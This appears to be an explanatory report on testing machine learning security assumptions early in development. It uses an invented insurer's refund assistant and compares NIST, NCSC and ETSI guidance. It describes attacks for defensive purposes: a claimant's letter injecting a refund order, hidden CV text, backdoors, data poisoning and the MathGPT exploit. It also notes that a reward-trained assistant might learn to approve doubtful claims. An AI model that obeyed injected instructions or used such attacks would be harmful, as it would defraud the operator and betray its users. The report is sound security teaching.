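# Testing Security Assumptions Early in Machine Learning Development

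## What a security assumption is and where machine learning adds new ones

A security assumption is something that must be true for a system to be secure but that the system's design does not guarantee. Every computer system has some. A payroll program, for example, is secure only if the people who hold its administrator passwords are honest, which the program cannot ensure. Machine learning systems, which find patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, have the usual assumptions and add others, such as that outsiders cannot alter the training data or that a model on a public website is the one its label describes. When such an assumption is false, a system can work well for its ordinary users and still be open to attack.

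Developers often make these assumptions without noticing. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cites research in which many machine learning practitioners did not know the specific weaknesses of common algorithms or lacked the tools to assess them. Data science courses do not always cover security, and security specialists may know little about training data.

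From here on, this report uses the invented example of an insurer that wants an assistant to help with claims. The insurer downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can obtain, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 2 million past customer emails. The finished assistant reads claim files and can issue refunds of up to £200.

### Assumptions, requirements, controls and risks

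An assumption is different from a requirement, a control or a risk, though they are easy to confuse. Ordinary software shows the difference most clearly. Suppose customers type a policy number into a box on the insurer's website, and the site looks it up in a database using SQL, the standard database language. The requirement, a property the system must have, is that customers see only their own policies. A careless developer pastes the customer's text directly into the SQL command. The security of that design now depends on the assumption that customers will type policy numbers and not fragments of SQL.

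The risk is that somebody types a command fragment and reads the whole customer table. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as a measure of how far a possible event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. A control is a safeguard that reduces the risk, and a parameterised query is a very good one here. It sends the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. The developer no longer needs the assumption because the design guarantees it.

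The insurer's assistant has a similar problem, but the same remedy isn't available. It must refund only valid claims. A claim file contains text that the claimant wrote, and the design assumes that the model will treat this text as information about the claim, not as instructions. A claimant could add a line ordering a £200 refund, and the model might obey it. The Record gives a similar example from recruitment, in which a candidate hides text in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview.

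Developers can try to detect injected instructions, train the model to give its real instructions priority, or mark which part of the input is data. But the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that developers may never be able to rule out the attack as they can with SQL injection. Even with these controls, the insurer still relies on the assumption, so it has to find out how often the assumption fails and design the rest of the system so that a failure is bearable.

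To tell a requirement from an assumption, it helps to ask who could make the statement true. It is a requirement if the developers can do so by building something. It is an assumption if its truth depends on other people or on behaviour that nobody has checked, which includes the belief that a control works.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over whole

Developers review code, test it and fix its faults to satisfy themselves that software is secure. This work is called assurance, and all of it still applies to machine learning. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that AI systems inherit much of the same risk as any other digital system.

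Some incidents have been of a familiar kind. In December 2022, attackers uploaded malicious files to PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular machine learning framework. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, an August 2023 post by Martin R for the NCSC, explains that imports from PyPI normally take precedence over other sources, so many users installed the false version. In effect, they had assumed that a package's name identified its maker.

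But the same methods establish less about a model than about a conventional program, partly because a model learns its behaviour from examples. A programmer who wants to limit refunds to valid claims writes a rule that a reviewer can read. Training a model produces no such rule, because it only adjusts numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples. Anyone who creates, processes or labels those examples therefore has a direct influence on what the model does, as the NCSC points out. A reviewer could find no fault in the insurer's training code and still not know whether some of the 2 million emails will teach the assistant to favour certain claims.

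Booth and colleagues also describe how the boundary between code and data blurs. A model file looks like data, but a file saved with Pickle, a widely used Python library, can run arbitrary code on the machine that loads it. Martin R suggests safer file formats and scanning tools, but warns that scanners may miss the most sophisticated exploits and puts most emphasis on trusted sources and known valid signatures. The boundary also blurs when a language model is running, because the model receives the operator's instructions and the claimant's letter as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes. It therefore lacks the two separate channels that made the parameterised query work in the database.

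A reviewer also cannot read weights as if they were source code. Booth and colleagues warn that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly with ease. A decision tree, by contrast, is fairly easy to inspect because it reaches its answer through a series of explicit tests, and the NCSC advises developers to start with interpretable techniques where they can. The insurer can hardly follow that advice if it wants software that reads letters, so it must rely on testing the software's behaviour.

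Those tests are weaker evidence than a proof. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under certain conditions, which serve as a published list of assumptions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no comparable information-theoretic proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and researchers have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. Developers mostly adopt a defence because it appears to work, and a new attack may defeat it.

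Repairing a flaw learned from training data also differs from repairing one in code. In March 2023 researchers found a critical fault in MLflow, a tool for managing machine learning projects, that let a remote attacker read any file on the host machine. As Martin R recounts, a fix followed quickly, and users had only to upgrade. If the insurer discovers that bad emails have shaped its assistant, there may be no code to correct. It may have to find and remove the emails, retrain the model and repeat its tests. For this reason, Booth and colleagues recommend that plans for dealing with a vulnerability account for the time and expense of rebuilding a model.

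### The main types of attack

Each type of attack exploits a different assumption, so it helps to learn the names of the attacks first. The usual reference is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST publishes as AI 100-2. The current edition is from March 2025. NIST's web page for it records a corrected file in April 2025 and a further error noted that June, and lists no successor. In a presentation, Vassilev describes the taxonomy as "maintained annually" but lists only the 2023 and 2025 editions and a placeholder for another. The link in the NCSC's principles leads to the 2023 edition.

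In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model so that the model produces the wrong output. Small changes to images have caused vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and people often cannot see the changes.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters, as a malicious supplier could do before anyone downloads the model file.

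A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input, such as a small square of white pixels in a picture. Attackers commonly plant one by poisoning, but to exploit it, somebody must also put the trigger into the input once the model is in use.

Extraction attacks steal information. In model extraction, an attacker learns a model's architecture or parameters, often by querying it many times, and may use the results to build a copy. Data extraction recovers pieces of the training data. A related attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a given record was in the training set, but even that could do harm if the record is an email about a medical claim.

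Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction against the operator's wishes. It is direct when the user types the text, and indirect when an attacker plants it in something the system will read later, such as a web page or a document. The dishonest claimant's letter is indirect prompt injection if the assistant's users are the insurer's own staff. The NCSC counts prompt injection as a form of evasion, whereas Vassilev and colleagues use the term evasion only for attacks on predictive systems, which classify or forecast, and treat prompt injection as a problem of generative systems.

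### Assumptions at each stage of the lifecycle

Teams divide the life of a machine learning system into different stages and often return to earlier ones. A common order, used below, is design, data collection, training or fine-tuning, evaluation, integration, release, operation and retirement. Many assumptions enter at every stage, and the ones described here are easy to miss.

During design, the insurer chooses to build on an open-weight model and may wrongly assume that attackers cannot practise their attacks in private. Anyone can download the same base model. The NCSC warns that knowing a system's parent model helps an adversary devise a transfer attack, developing it on a related model and then using it on the real target.

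When the insurer collects 2 million emails from its own archive, it makes the unspoken assumption that nobody who wrote or labelled them wanted the model to misbehave. Customers wrote many of the emails, and anybody can send an email to an insurer, but the insurer is likely to think of them all as its own data.

Developers who fine-tune a downloaded model assume that the file is the model named on the download page, and nothing in the fine-tuning process checks that it is. The NCSC describes a case in which researchers altered a language model to produce false output and uploaded it to a public hub disguised as a clean version of a popular model.

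Evaluators usually assume that a model will behave in use as it did in tests. That may be reasonable for accuracy on everyday claims, but it is unreliable for backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation to be effective, so a test set drawn from everyday claims will probably not contain it.

Integration joins the model to other software, whose developers tend to assume that the model's output is safe to act on. This assumption failed in MathGPT, a system that converted plain-language questions into code for mathematical operations. Martin R recounts that a security researcher found that MathGPT evaluated user-submitted text as code, used this to get into the machine hosting the model, and extracted an API key (a credential that one program uses to gain access to another) before disclosing the attack. The developers of the insurer's payment system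 would make a similar mistake if they let it accept every refund request from the assistant as though a member of staff had approved it.

The obvious assumption at release is that the model file going live is the one the team evaluated. Someone may have swapped or altered the file after the evaluation, by accident or on purpose. Booth and colleagues recommend publishing cryptographic hashes or digital signatures, which let a recipient check whether a file has changed.

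Once the assistant is in operation, the insurer will probably want to train it on newer emails. The NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new model, so the insurer can't assume that the old test results still hold. Retraining can make a model lose correct behaviour, and the results may differ most near the limits of what the old model could do. A team may retrain a model without realising it, because the NCSC's definition of continual learning includes any arrangement where data collected during operation affects the model's behaviour.

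When the insurer retires the assistant, it may delete the emails and assume that the information in them is gone. The NCSC regards a model as a representation of its training data, and notes that attackers can use membership inference and similar methods to recover information about that data. An old copy of the assistant on a forgotten server could still reveal something about the customers.

### What "early" means

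Testing an assumption early means testing it before making a decision that would be hard to reverse. The right time therefore differs from one assumption to another, and it may come before any model exists.

For example, on the first day of the project, the developers of the insurer's refund-issuing assistant can use a few lines of code in its place to check whether the payment system rejects a refund of £201. Before fine-tuning, they should check who wrote the emails, because deleting a suspect email from an archive is easy, while removing its influence from a trained model may mean training again. Testing resistance to prompt injection does require a model, but the developers can run a first test on the base model before the insurer commits to using it.

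The NCSC argues that building security in from the start prevents costly redesigns, and that finding vulnerabilities at the design stage leaves less to mitigate in a working system. It also warns that work begun in a loosely secured research environment can leave weaknesses that are hard to remove when the product moves into production. Booth and colleagues also expect attention to security during design to make development more efficient. Neither publication quantifies the saving. The reasoning still seems sound, because by release the insurer will have paid for fine-tuning, evaluation and integration, and a fault in the emails could force it to redo much of that work.

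Developers have to act on some assumptions before they have fully tested them, and some cannot be fully tested yet. Booth and colleagues point out that a model's final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning. If the base model resists prompt injection in an early test, the insurer has a reason to choose it, but fine-tuning will change the weights, so the developers will have to run the test again.

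## What government and industry guidance asks developers to test, and when

Three public documents cover early security testing in some detail. They are a NIST profile for organisations that build AI models or use them in software, the NCSC machine learning principles already quoted, and a December 2025 standard from ETSI, a European standards body. Most of their advice on timing is the same: developers should study the threats during design, check data and acquired models before relying on them, and test before release and again after important changes.

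None of these three documents is binding on its own, although a contract or a law could require the insurer to follow one. All three leave the insurer to decide how good a test result has to be.

### NIST's framework and its profile for AI

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) is advice on developing secure software of any kind. NIST's web page for the framework lists its practices in four groups. Prepare the Organization (PO) covers the people, processes and tools a developer needs. Protect the Software (PS) covers protecting code from theft and tampering. Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) contains most of the work on design and testing, and Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) deals with flaws that remain after release. Each practice consists of tasks with their own codes, so PW.8.2 is a task under the eighth PW practice.

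NIST wrote the framework for software in general. In July 2024 it added a community profile, SP 800-218A, the document by Booth and colleagues quoted earlier. A community profile is a version of the framework adapted to one use. SP 800-218A keeps most of the original tasks word for word, changes a few, adds some new ones and attaches advice about AI to many of them. Developers need the SSDF as well, because it contains the general instructions for each task.

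The profile has three audiences. Model producers develop their own models, system producers build software on a model, and acquirers buy products or services that contain AI. The insurer is a system producer because it builds on somebody else's model. It also does part of a model producer's work when it fine-tunes that model, since the profile's scope includes fine-tuning. Where several organisations are involved, Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement on who is responsible for each task and how each party will show it has done its share.

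Organisations outside the US government may use the profile voluntarily. Booth and colleagues call it a starting point and expect users to adapt it or omit parts. They suggest a priority for each task to help users choose. High means the task is critically important compared with the others, Medium means it directly supports the security of model development, and Low means it is beneficial but generally no more important than most.

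The advice attached to a task also varies in strength. A recommendation is something an organisation should do, while a consideration is something it should think about doing. Even a High task can carry advice that is only a consideration. PO.5.1, for example, is a High task to separate and protect each development environment. Its more specific advice to isolate execution environments from each other, which would help keep a test away from live systems, is a consideration that applies "to the extent feasible".

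### What the profile contains on testing

The earliest relevant task, PW.1.1, is to model the risks, and it has High priority. One way to do this is to write a threat model, which describes what an attacker could target, who the attacker might be, what route they could take and what the effect would be. Booth and colleagues recommend including threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, malicious content in inputs and outputs, prompts that cause a denial of service, supply chain attacks, theft of model weights and badly configured data pipelines.

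They also suggest checking that the model does not make significant security decisions without a human in the loop, but they do not define "significant". A single £200 refund probably doesn't qualify. But if the payment system pays every refund the assistant requests without checking it, 10,000 false refunds would cost £2 million, so the insurer should consider the total as well as the limit on each refund.

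Under PW.2.1, also rated High, developers should review the design against its security requirements and the risks already identified. The review needs both automated checks and at least one qualified person who took no part in the design, whereas the original SSDF accepts either. Booth and colleagues add no advice specific to AI here, though it would be useful because choosing a reviewer is harder than usual. Someone who knows payment systems but not language models may see no problem with a design that passes a claimant's letter straight to the model. The insurer could still hold this review before downloading anything.

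The third practice in the PW group, which concerns data integrity, has no counterpart in the original framework. Its first task, PW.3.1, has High priority and is to analyse data for signs of poisoning, tampering, bias and homogeneity before using it to train, test, fine-tune or align a model (adjust its behaviour to fit its developers' intentions). Booth and colleagues list methods that include anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and suggest having a person examine the data too. Including test data is sensible, because if an attacker can alter the emails that the insurer sets aside for testing, a bad model may get a good score.

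Task PW.3.2 is to track provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed it. Its priority is only Medium, perhaps because the task is often impossible to complete. Booth and colleagues accept that provenance is not always known and ask developers to document the gaps. The insurer may know which address sent each email but not which employee or contractor labelled it five years ago, and under this task it should record that the labeller is unknown.

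PW.3.3, another Medium task, is to include adversarial samples (examples made to mislead the model) in the training and testing data. Because such samples could do damage if they ended up in the wrong place, Booth and colleagues recommend testing them and controlling their use.

Acquired models come under PW.4.4, which has High priority. Before using one, a developer should verify its integrity, provenance and security, then scan and thoroughly test it for vulnerabilities and malicious content. The same applies to datasets, configuration parameters and adaptation layers (small additions that specialise a model). Elsewhere in the profile, Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider using an existing model instead of creating a new one. The insurer did this and avoided the expense of training a model from scratch, but it took on the checks in PW.4.4.

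Two High tasks cover testing in the ordinary sense. Under PW.8.1, an organisation decides which kinds of test it needs, such as unit tests of single components, integration tests of components working together, penetration tests, and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Booth and colleagues suggest automating tests where possible so that developers can repeat them as the system changes.

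Under PW.8.2, developers design the tests, run them and record the results. The profile adds that developers should retest a model after retraining it or adding a new data source. These two occasions do not cover every change that could matter to the insurer. A new system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a language model, would alter the assistant's behaviour without retraining or new training data.

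### The current status of the NIST documents

Executive Order 14306, signed in June 2025, told NIST to update the SSDF. NIST published a draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) on 17 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. In a presentation on the update, NIST gave 31 March 2026 as the deadline for the final text. It seems to have missed that date, because the SSDF web page, updated on 13 April 2026, still described version 1.1 as current. A supplier that claims to follow version 1.2 should therefore say whether it means the draft.

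The draft adds two practices. PO.6 covers improving security processes over time, and PS.4 covers making software updates robust and reliable, which includes testing them before delivery. NIST also revised or added examples for several existing tasks, including risk modelling, checking acquired components, and testing. These changes matter to AI developers because the 2024 profile supplements version 1.1. If version 1.2 replaces version 1.1, someone will have to check that the profile still fits.

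The executive order that called for the profile is also no longer in force. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Issued in October 2023, it required NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and for dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. NIST (2025) presented the profile as support for the order until the revocation, but its page for April 2026 no longer does.

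Revoking the order did not withdraw the profile, which NIST still listed as final in March 2026. The profile refers to the order throughout and takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from it, but the testing advice doesn't depend on the order or that definition. The profile was voluntary for private companies before January 2025 and still is.

The profile describes what to do but seldom how, which is a more practical shortcoming. Booth and colleagues say NIST might add short implementation examples later. A separate project shows how to carry out SSDF tasks in an automated development pipeline. In March, NIST (2026) released a working version of its guide, which uses commercially available products. The comment period for NIST's *DevSecOps Practices* (2026) runs from 24 September to 9 November. The guide covers the general framework, so the insurer could use it to automate code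 scans and signature checks but would have to add the tests of its model.

In August 2025, NIST proposed control overlays, which adapt the security controls in its general catalogue, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI, such as fine-tuned models and agents. In December, it issued a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Both also cover systems in operation, which the 2024 profile excludes. A company planning its tests will get more from the PW tasks, because neither of the newer documents was intended as a testing manual.

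### The UK principles and the joint guidelines

The NCSC wrote its machine learning principles for anyone who develops, deploys or operates a system with a machine learning component. The principles are advice, and the NCSC says they are neither a checklist nor a complete framework for grading a system. They also cover ordinary predictive models, such as a small model the insurer might use to score claims for likely fraud, whereas the NIST profile covers only generative AI and dual-use foundation models.

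Principle 1.2 is to model the threats to the system. The NCSC recommends starting with a high-level threat model and refining it during development. Developers should suppose that the machine learning model has failed and work out what would happen next. They should ask what would follow if its error rate suddenly rose, whether from an attack or a change in the incoming data, and how anyone would notice, since they can't rely on the model to report its own errors.

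The insurer can answer much of this on paper. Suppose the assistant begins to approve one false claim in ten. If the only check is a monthly review by the finance department, attackers may have four weeks to collect refunds. The insurer might then add a daily limit or have staff inspect a sample of refunds. The NCSC suggests placing controls outside the model, such as if-then rules. It also suggests documenting the model's limitations and the range of values it may produce, so that the people who design the rest of the system can allow for them.

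Principle 1.4, on analysing vulnerabilities, gives the clearest advice on timing in the three documents. The NCSC wants developers to apply a "red teaming mindset" at regular intervals and whenever they make key design decisions. It recognises that many organisations cannot afford a dedicated red team, and says that thinking like an attacker can inform the design even without a full exercise. For example, when the insurer decides to let the assistant issue refunds, a claims handler, a developer and a security specialist could spend an afternoon working out how an attacker could use this to steal money.

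A formal security review should follow before the model or system goes into production. The NCSC also recommends running automated tests throughout development and names several open source tools, including Counterfit, which brings together a number of attack frameworks, and CleverHans, a library for measuring vulnerability to adversarial examples. These tools try known attacks, so they are better at catching a weakness that comes back after a change than at finding a new one.

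The principles underpin the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the NCSC and its US counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published with agencies from other countries in November 2023. These non-binding guidelines are for providers of AI systems, including those who build on other companies' models. They recommend threat modelling at the design stage and releasing a system only after a suitable security evaluation, such as benchmarking or red teaming. The guidelines matter mainly because so many governments endorsed them. The NCSC's own principles are more useful for learning how to carry out the work.

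### The European standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, is the most formal of the three documents. ETSI adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Compliance is voluntary unless legislation or a contract requires it, but a company must meet the standard to claim that it conforms.

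A provision with "shall" is a requirement, and one with "should" is a recommendation that a company can decline and still claim conformity. ETSI addresses each provision to one or more groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators deploy and maintain it, and Data Custodians control the data. The insurer belongs to all three groups because it adapts the model, runs the assistant and owns the archive of emails.

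Clause 5.1.2, on design, consists mainly of requirements. When deciding whether to create a system, the developer or operator must document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and the ways to reduce them. Most companies would not think of involving a security team this early. The developer or operator must also assess the AI-specific risks of any external component, and ensure that the design can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures.

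The same clause also requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, and that someone assess the risk of each permission. The insurer's developers would have to explain why the assistant needs access to the payment system and why £200 is the right limit. They could do this long before they had a model to test.

Clause 5.1.3 requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage the risks, and to do so again whenever they introduce or update a setting or configuration option, at any stage of the lifecycle. On its face, that includes a change to the system prompt, which the NIST profile's two retesting conditions do not cover. However, the clause does not require anyone to repeat a test.

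The wording is weaker for attacks specific to AI. Threat modelling "should" include regular reviews and "should" address data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive training data from a model's outputs. The insurer could therefore leave poisoning out of its threat model without violating that provision, but it would struggle to show that the design withstands adversarial attacks it had never considered. Developers shall tell operators about any threat they find but cannot resolve, and operators shall tell users.

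Clause 5.2.5 requires developers to ensure that every model, application and system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment, and requires operators to test before deployment. The rest of the clause is recommendations. Companies should use independent testers with relevant skills, and developers should share their findings with operators. Developers should also check that outputs do not let people reconstruct private parts of the model or its training data, or give users unintended influence over the system. That last recommendation is the closest the clause comes to a test for prompt injection.

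Two provisions elsewhere in the standard affect when tests happen. Under clause 5.2.3, developers and operators must re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, so the insurer can't simply accept the scores that came with its downloaded model. Under clause 5.4.1, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. ETSI does not define "major", and a company under pressure to release will be tempted to call its updates minor.

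A company could satisfy all the "shall" provisions on testing in clause 5.2.5 with a single round of tests just before launch. The standard does require early work, but only analysis and documentation. This is a weakness in the standard for anyone who wants to find false assumptions while they are still easy to correct. The NCSC's advice to think like an attacker at each key decision is more useful for that, although no one can enforce it.

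### The three documents by lifecycle stage

The table below lists the main provisions on testing and related checks at each stage, using the letters and numbers from the original documents.

| Stage | Booth and colleagues | NCSC | ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Model the risks (PW.1.1, High); review the design independently (PW.2.1, High) | Build a high-level threat model (1.2); think like an attacker at key decisions (1.4) | Shall assess risks when deciding whether to build (5.1.2-1); shall analyse threats (5.1.3-1) |
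| Data collection | Analyse data for poisoning and tampering (PW.3.1, High); track provenance (PW.3.2, Medium) | Use trusted sources, and untrusted data only as a last resort (2.1) | Shall check and sanitise data (5.2.1-4.1); shall document the source of public training data (5.2.4-2) |
| Training or fine-tuning | Verify and test acquired models before use (PW.4.4, High) | Run automated security tests throughout development (1.4) | Shall assess external components (5.1.2-4); shall re-run evaluations on released models (5.2.3-3) |
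| Evaluation | Choose the types of test (PW.8.1, High); test all models and record the results (PW.8.2, High) | Apply a red teaming mindset at regular intervals (1.4) | Should use independent testers (5.2.5-2.1); should check outputs for unintended influence (5.2.5-4.1) |
| Integration | Validate inputs and outputs (PW.5.1, High) | Work out how a failed model would affect the wider system (1.2) | Shall limit permissions and assess their risk (5.1.2-6) |
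| Release | Provide hashes or signatures (PS.2.1, Medium) | Hold a formal security review (1.4) | Shall test before release and before deployment (5.2.5-1, 5.2.5-2) |
| Operation | Outside the stated scope, but scan and test models frequently (RV.1.2, Medium) | Monitor and log user activity (3.2); manage the risks of continual learning (4.1) | Should test major updates as new versions (5.4.1-2); should monitor performance (5.4.2-4) |
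| Retirement | Set criteria for ceasing to use a model (RV.2.2, High) | Decommission assets appropriately (5.1) | Shall securely delete applicable data and configuration details (5.5.1-2) |

### What the industry frameworks add

Governments borrow heavily from industry for their lists of attacks and testing methods. In its clause on threats, ETSI refers readers to MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and Google's Secure AI Framework, among others, though a company can conform to the standard without using any of them. Booth and colleagues link many of their tasks to the ten main risks to language model applications listed by OWASP, a software security non-profit. These industry documents are also voluntary, and most are free.

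MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, with mitigations and case studies. According to the NCSC, it draws on real attacks, red-team demonstrations and academic research. A developer can go through the techniques one at a time and ask whether each would work on their system, though this won't cover attacks that nobody has yet described. The case studies are probably the best starting point for the insurer, because they show how an attacker combines several steps.

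Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, first published in 2019, tells security engineers to assume that an attacker has compromised both their training data and its supplier. It also lists questions for a security review, such as how the team would know if someone had tampered with the data. The insurer's developers, unlike in the usual approach, would start by assuming that some of the 2 million emails were malicious and would have to show how they could detect them or limit the harm.

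Microsoft has also reported on attacking its own products. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise testers to consider what a system can do and where people will use it before choosing attacks. They found that simple techniques often work as well as sophisticated ones. They also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, in which testers run a fixed set of questions and compare scores. A benchmark might show how often the insurer's base model obeys injected instructions in general, but it wouldn't reveal that a claimant can get two refunds by sending the same letter twice. Because Microsoft employees tested Microsoft products, the paper is better evidence about testing methods than about how secure those products are.

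Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), from 2023, is more general. Its main advice is to extend an organisation's existing security measures to AI and to judge an AI system's risks in the context of the business that uses it. This could help the insurer's managers assign responsibilities, but a tester would need more specific guidance.

Two OWASP publications are closer to a tester's daily work. The AI Exchange is an open guide to threats and the controls against them. The *AI Testing Guide* (2025) contains individual tests, grouped by whether they concern the application, the model, the infrastructure or the data. Each test has an objective, a method and a description of the results that would indicate a problem. Of the publications described here, the *AI Testing Guide* comes closest to instructions that a team could follow, but the insurer would still have to rewrite the attacks to suit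 claims and refunds.

In July, CIS and SAFECode (2026), two software security non-profits, released version 1.1 of *Secure by Design*, an industry guide to assessing developers. They based it on the SSDF and linked the SSDF's practices to documents and other evidence that a developer could show a customer. The new version covers applications that include AI in more detail. CIS and SAFECode also want developers to test and review AI-written code in the same way as human-written code, and Booth and colleagues likewise make no distinction between the two.

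### What the guidance leaves out

The largest omission is a pass mark. If the insurer sends its assistant 100 letters containing hidden instructions and the assistant follows three, the insurer has done the testing that all three government documents recommend, but none of them gives a figure for deciding whether to go ahead. NIST's profile does include a task to define criteria for security checks, PO.4.1, but it leaves the criteria to each organisation and gives the task only Medium priority. ETSI lets operators weigh the cost of a control and their tolerance of risk. The NCSC expects testing standards to emerge as the field matures.

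There is a good reason not to set a single pass mark. Three failures in 100 might be acceptable if the assistant only drafted replies for staff to check, but not if it sent refunds without supervision. Without a set mark, however, two companies can follow the same guidance and release systems with very different weaknesses, and a customer who knows only that both companies tested their products cannot tell the difference. A company can also look at its results first and then choose a pass mark that it has already met.

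Another problem is that NIST's profile excludes deployment and operation, although its tasks include logging a model's inputs and outputs and testing the model frequently after release. It does cover the integration of a model into other software. The insurer can therefore use it to check the connection between the assistant and the payment system, but will need other guidance on matters such as who may change the assistant's settings once it is live. The NCSC's principles and ETSI's standard both cover operation and retirement. The NIST profile also covers only cybersecurity, and Booth and colleagues refer readers elsewhere for risks such as bias and breaches of privacy.

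The NCSC says its principles do not specifically cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers commonly use this method to train language models, so the exclusion affects many of these models. If the insurer rewarded its assistant for closing claims quickly, the assistant might learn to approve doubtful ones, and an attacker who could alter the rewards could deliberately teach it to do so. The NIST profile addresses a small part of this problem. Booth and colleagues recommend storing reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, separately from the main model and its data, and checking any reward model that comes from somebody else. They include no task devoted to testing whether the rewards themselves encourage insecure behaviour.

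The documents also contain no direct instruction to list a design's security assumptions. The closest task in the NIST profile is PW.1.2 (Medium priority), which is to keep a record of security requirements, risks and design decisions. A careful team would probably write down many of its assumptions in this record, but it would probably miss the ones it made without noticing.

### Whether developers know and follow the advice

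The evidence on what practitioners know is older than most of the guidance. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and reported that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The interviews predate the wide commercial use of language models, and 28 organisations are too few to represent the industry.

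For a larger study, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, which first appeared in 2022, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry. This is the research the NCSC cites on practitioners' lack of knowledge. Prior knowledge of machine learning security affected how people perceived the threats, and organisations put more defences in place if they had met attacks or expected to become a target. This suggests that a company that has never noticed an attack may see little reason to look for one, even if its assumptions are no safer than other companies'.

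Neither study can show how many developers follow the NIST profile or the European standard, because both studies predate them. A new survey would have to ask developers more than whether they test their models, because a company that tried ten prompts the day before launch could answer yes as truthfully as one that tested every important assumption during design.

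## Listing a design's security assumptions and choosing which to test first

A threat model is the best source for a list of assumptions, but developers have to write the list deliberately. Van Landuyt and Joosen observed in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (2021) that people who model threats tend to leave their assumptions implicit. *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling* (2024), which summarizes the same research, adds that assumptions help set the scope of the work but often get little attention. The assumptions studied came mostly from students, with some from experts, so the findings may not apply well to experienced teams.

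*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes the process through four questions from Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard book on the subject: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Teams uncover most assumptions while answering the first two.

### From a diagram to a list

The team begins by drawing a data flow diagram, which shows where data comes from, where the system stores it, what processes it and where it goes. In the insurer's diagram, an archive stores customers' emails. The fine-tuning process uses emails from the archive and a base model that the insurer downloads from a public website. Once the assistant is running, each new email passes through an input filter, a program that looks for hidden instructions, before it reaches the model. The model also receives a claim file from the claims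 database and sends refund requests to the payment system. A separate test environment holds copies of most of these parts.

Next, the team marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that different people control or that deserve different degrees of trust. *Threat Modeling Data Analysis in Socio-technical Systems* (2017) explains that a system needs to validate data coming in across a boundary and may need to inspect data going out. The boundary between customers and the email archive is fairly obvious. The one between the model and the payment system is easier to miss because the insurer owns both, but it exists because a claimant's letter can influence what the model requests.

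The team then describes each attacker it wants to resist, including the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. One might be a claimant who wants refunds, knows which open-weight model the insurer uses and can send unlimited emails. Another might upload an altered model to a public website and have no contact with the insurer. These details affect the tests, because the insurer learns little about an attacker who has studied the input filter from a tester who knows nothing about it.

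An attacker may also be a legitimate user. In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers confirm each other's identity. In 1995, Gavin Lowe showed that a dishonest participant could use it to impersonate someone else. *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols* (2023) uses this protocol as an example and tries to identify the assumptions behind the flaw. It recommends that designers record their assumptions about participants' behavior and the argument that the protocol is correct if those assumptions hold. The insurer's dishonest claimant could likewise be a real policyholder with a real claim, so checking customers' identities would not be enough.

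For each boundary, the team now asks what must be true for it to hold. STRIDE, a Microsoft technique, can prompt ideas. It is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts can apply it to each element of the diagram or to each interaction between elements. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) explains that both versions come with a table showing which threats to consider where, because the number of threats soon becomes unmanageable without one. As a simpler set of prompts, the NCSC suggests considering the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each part.

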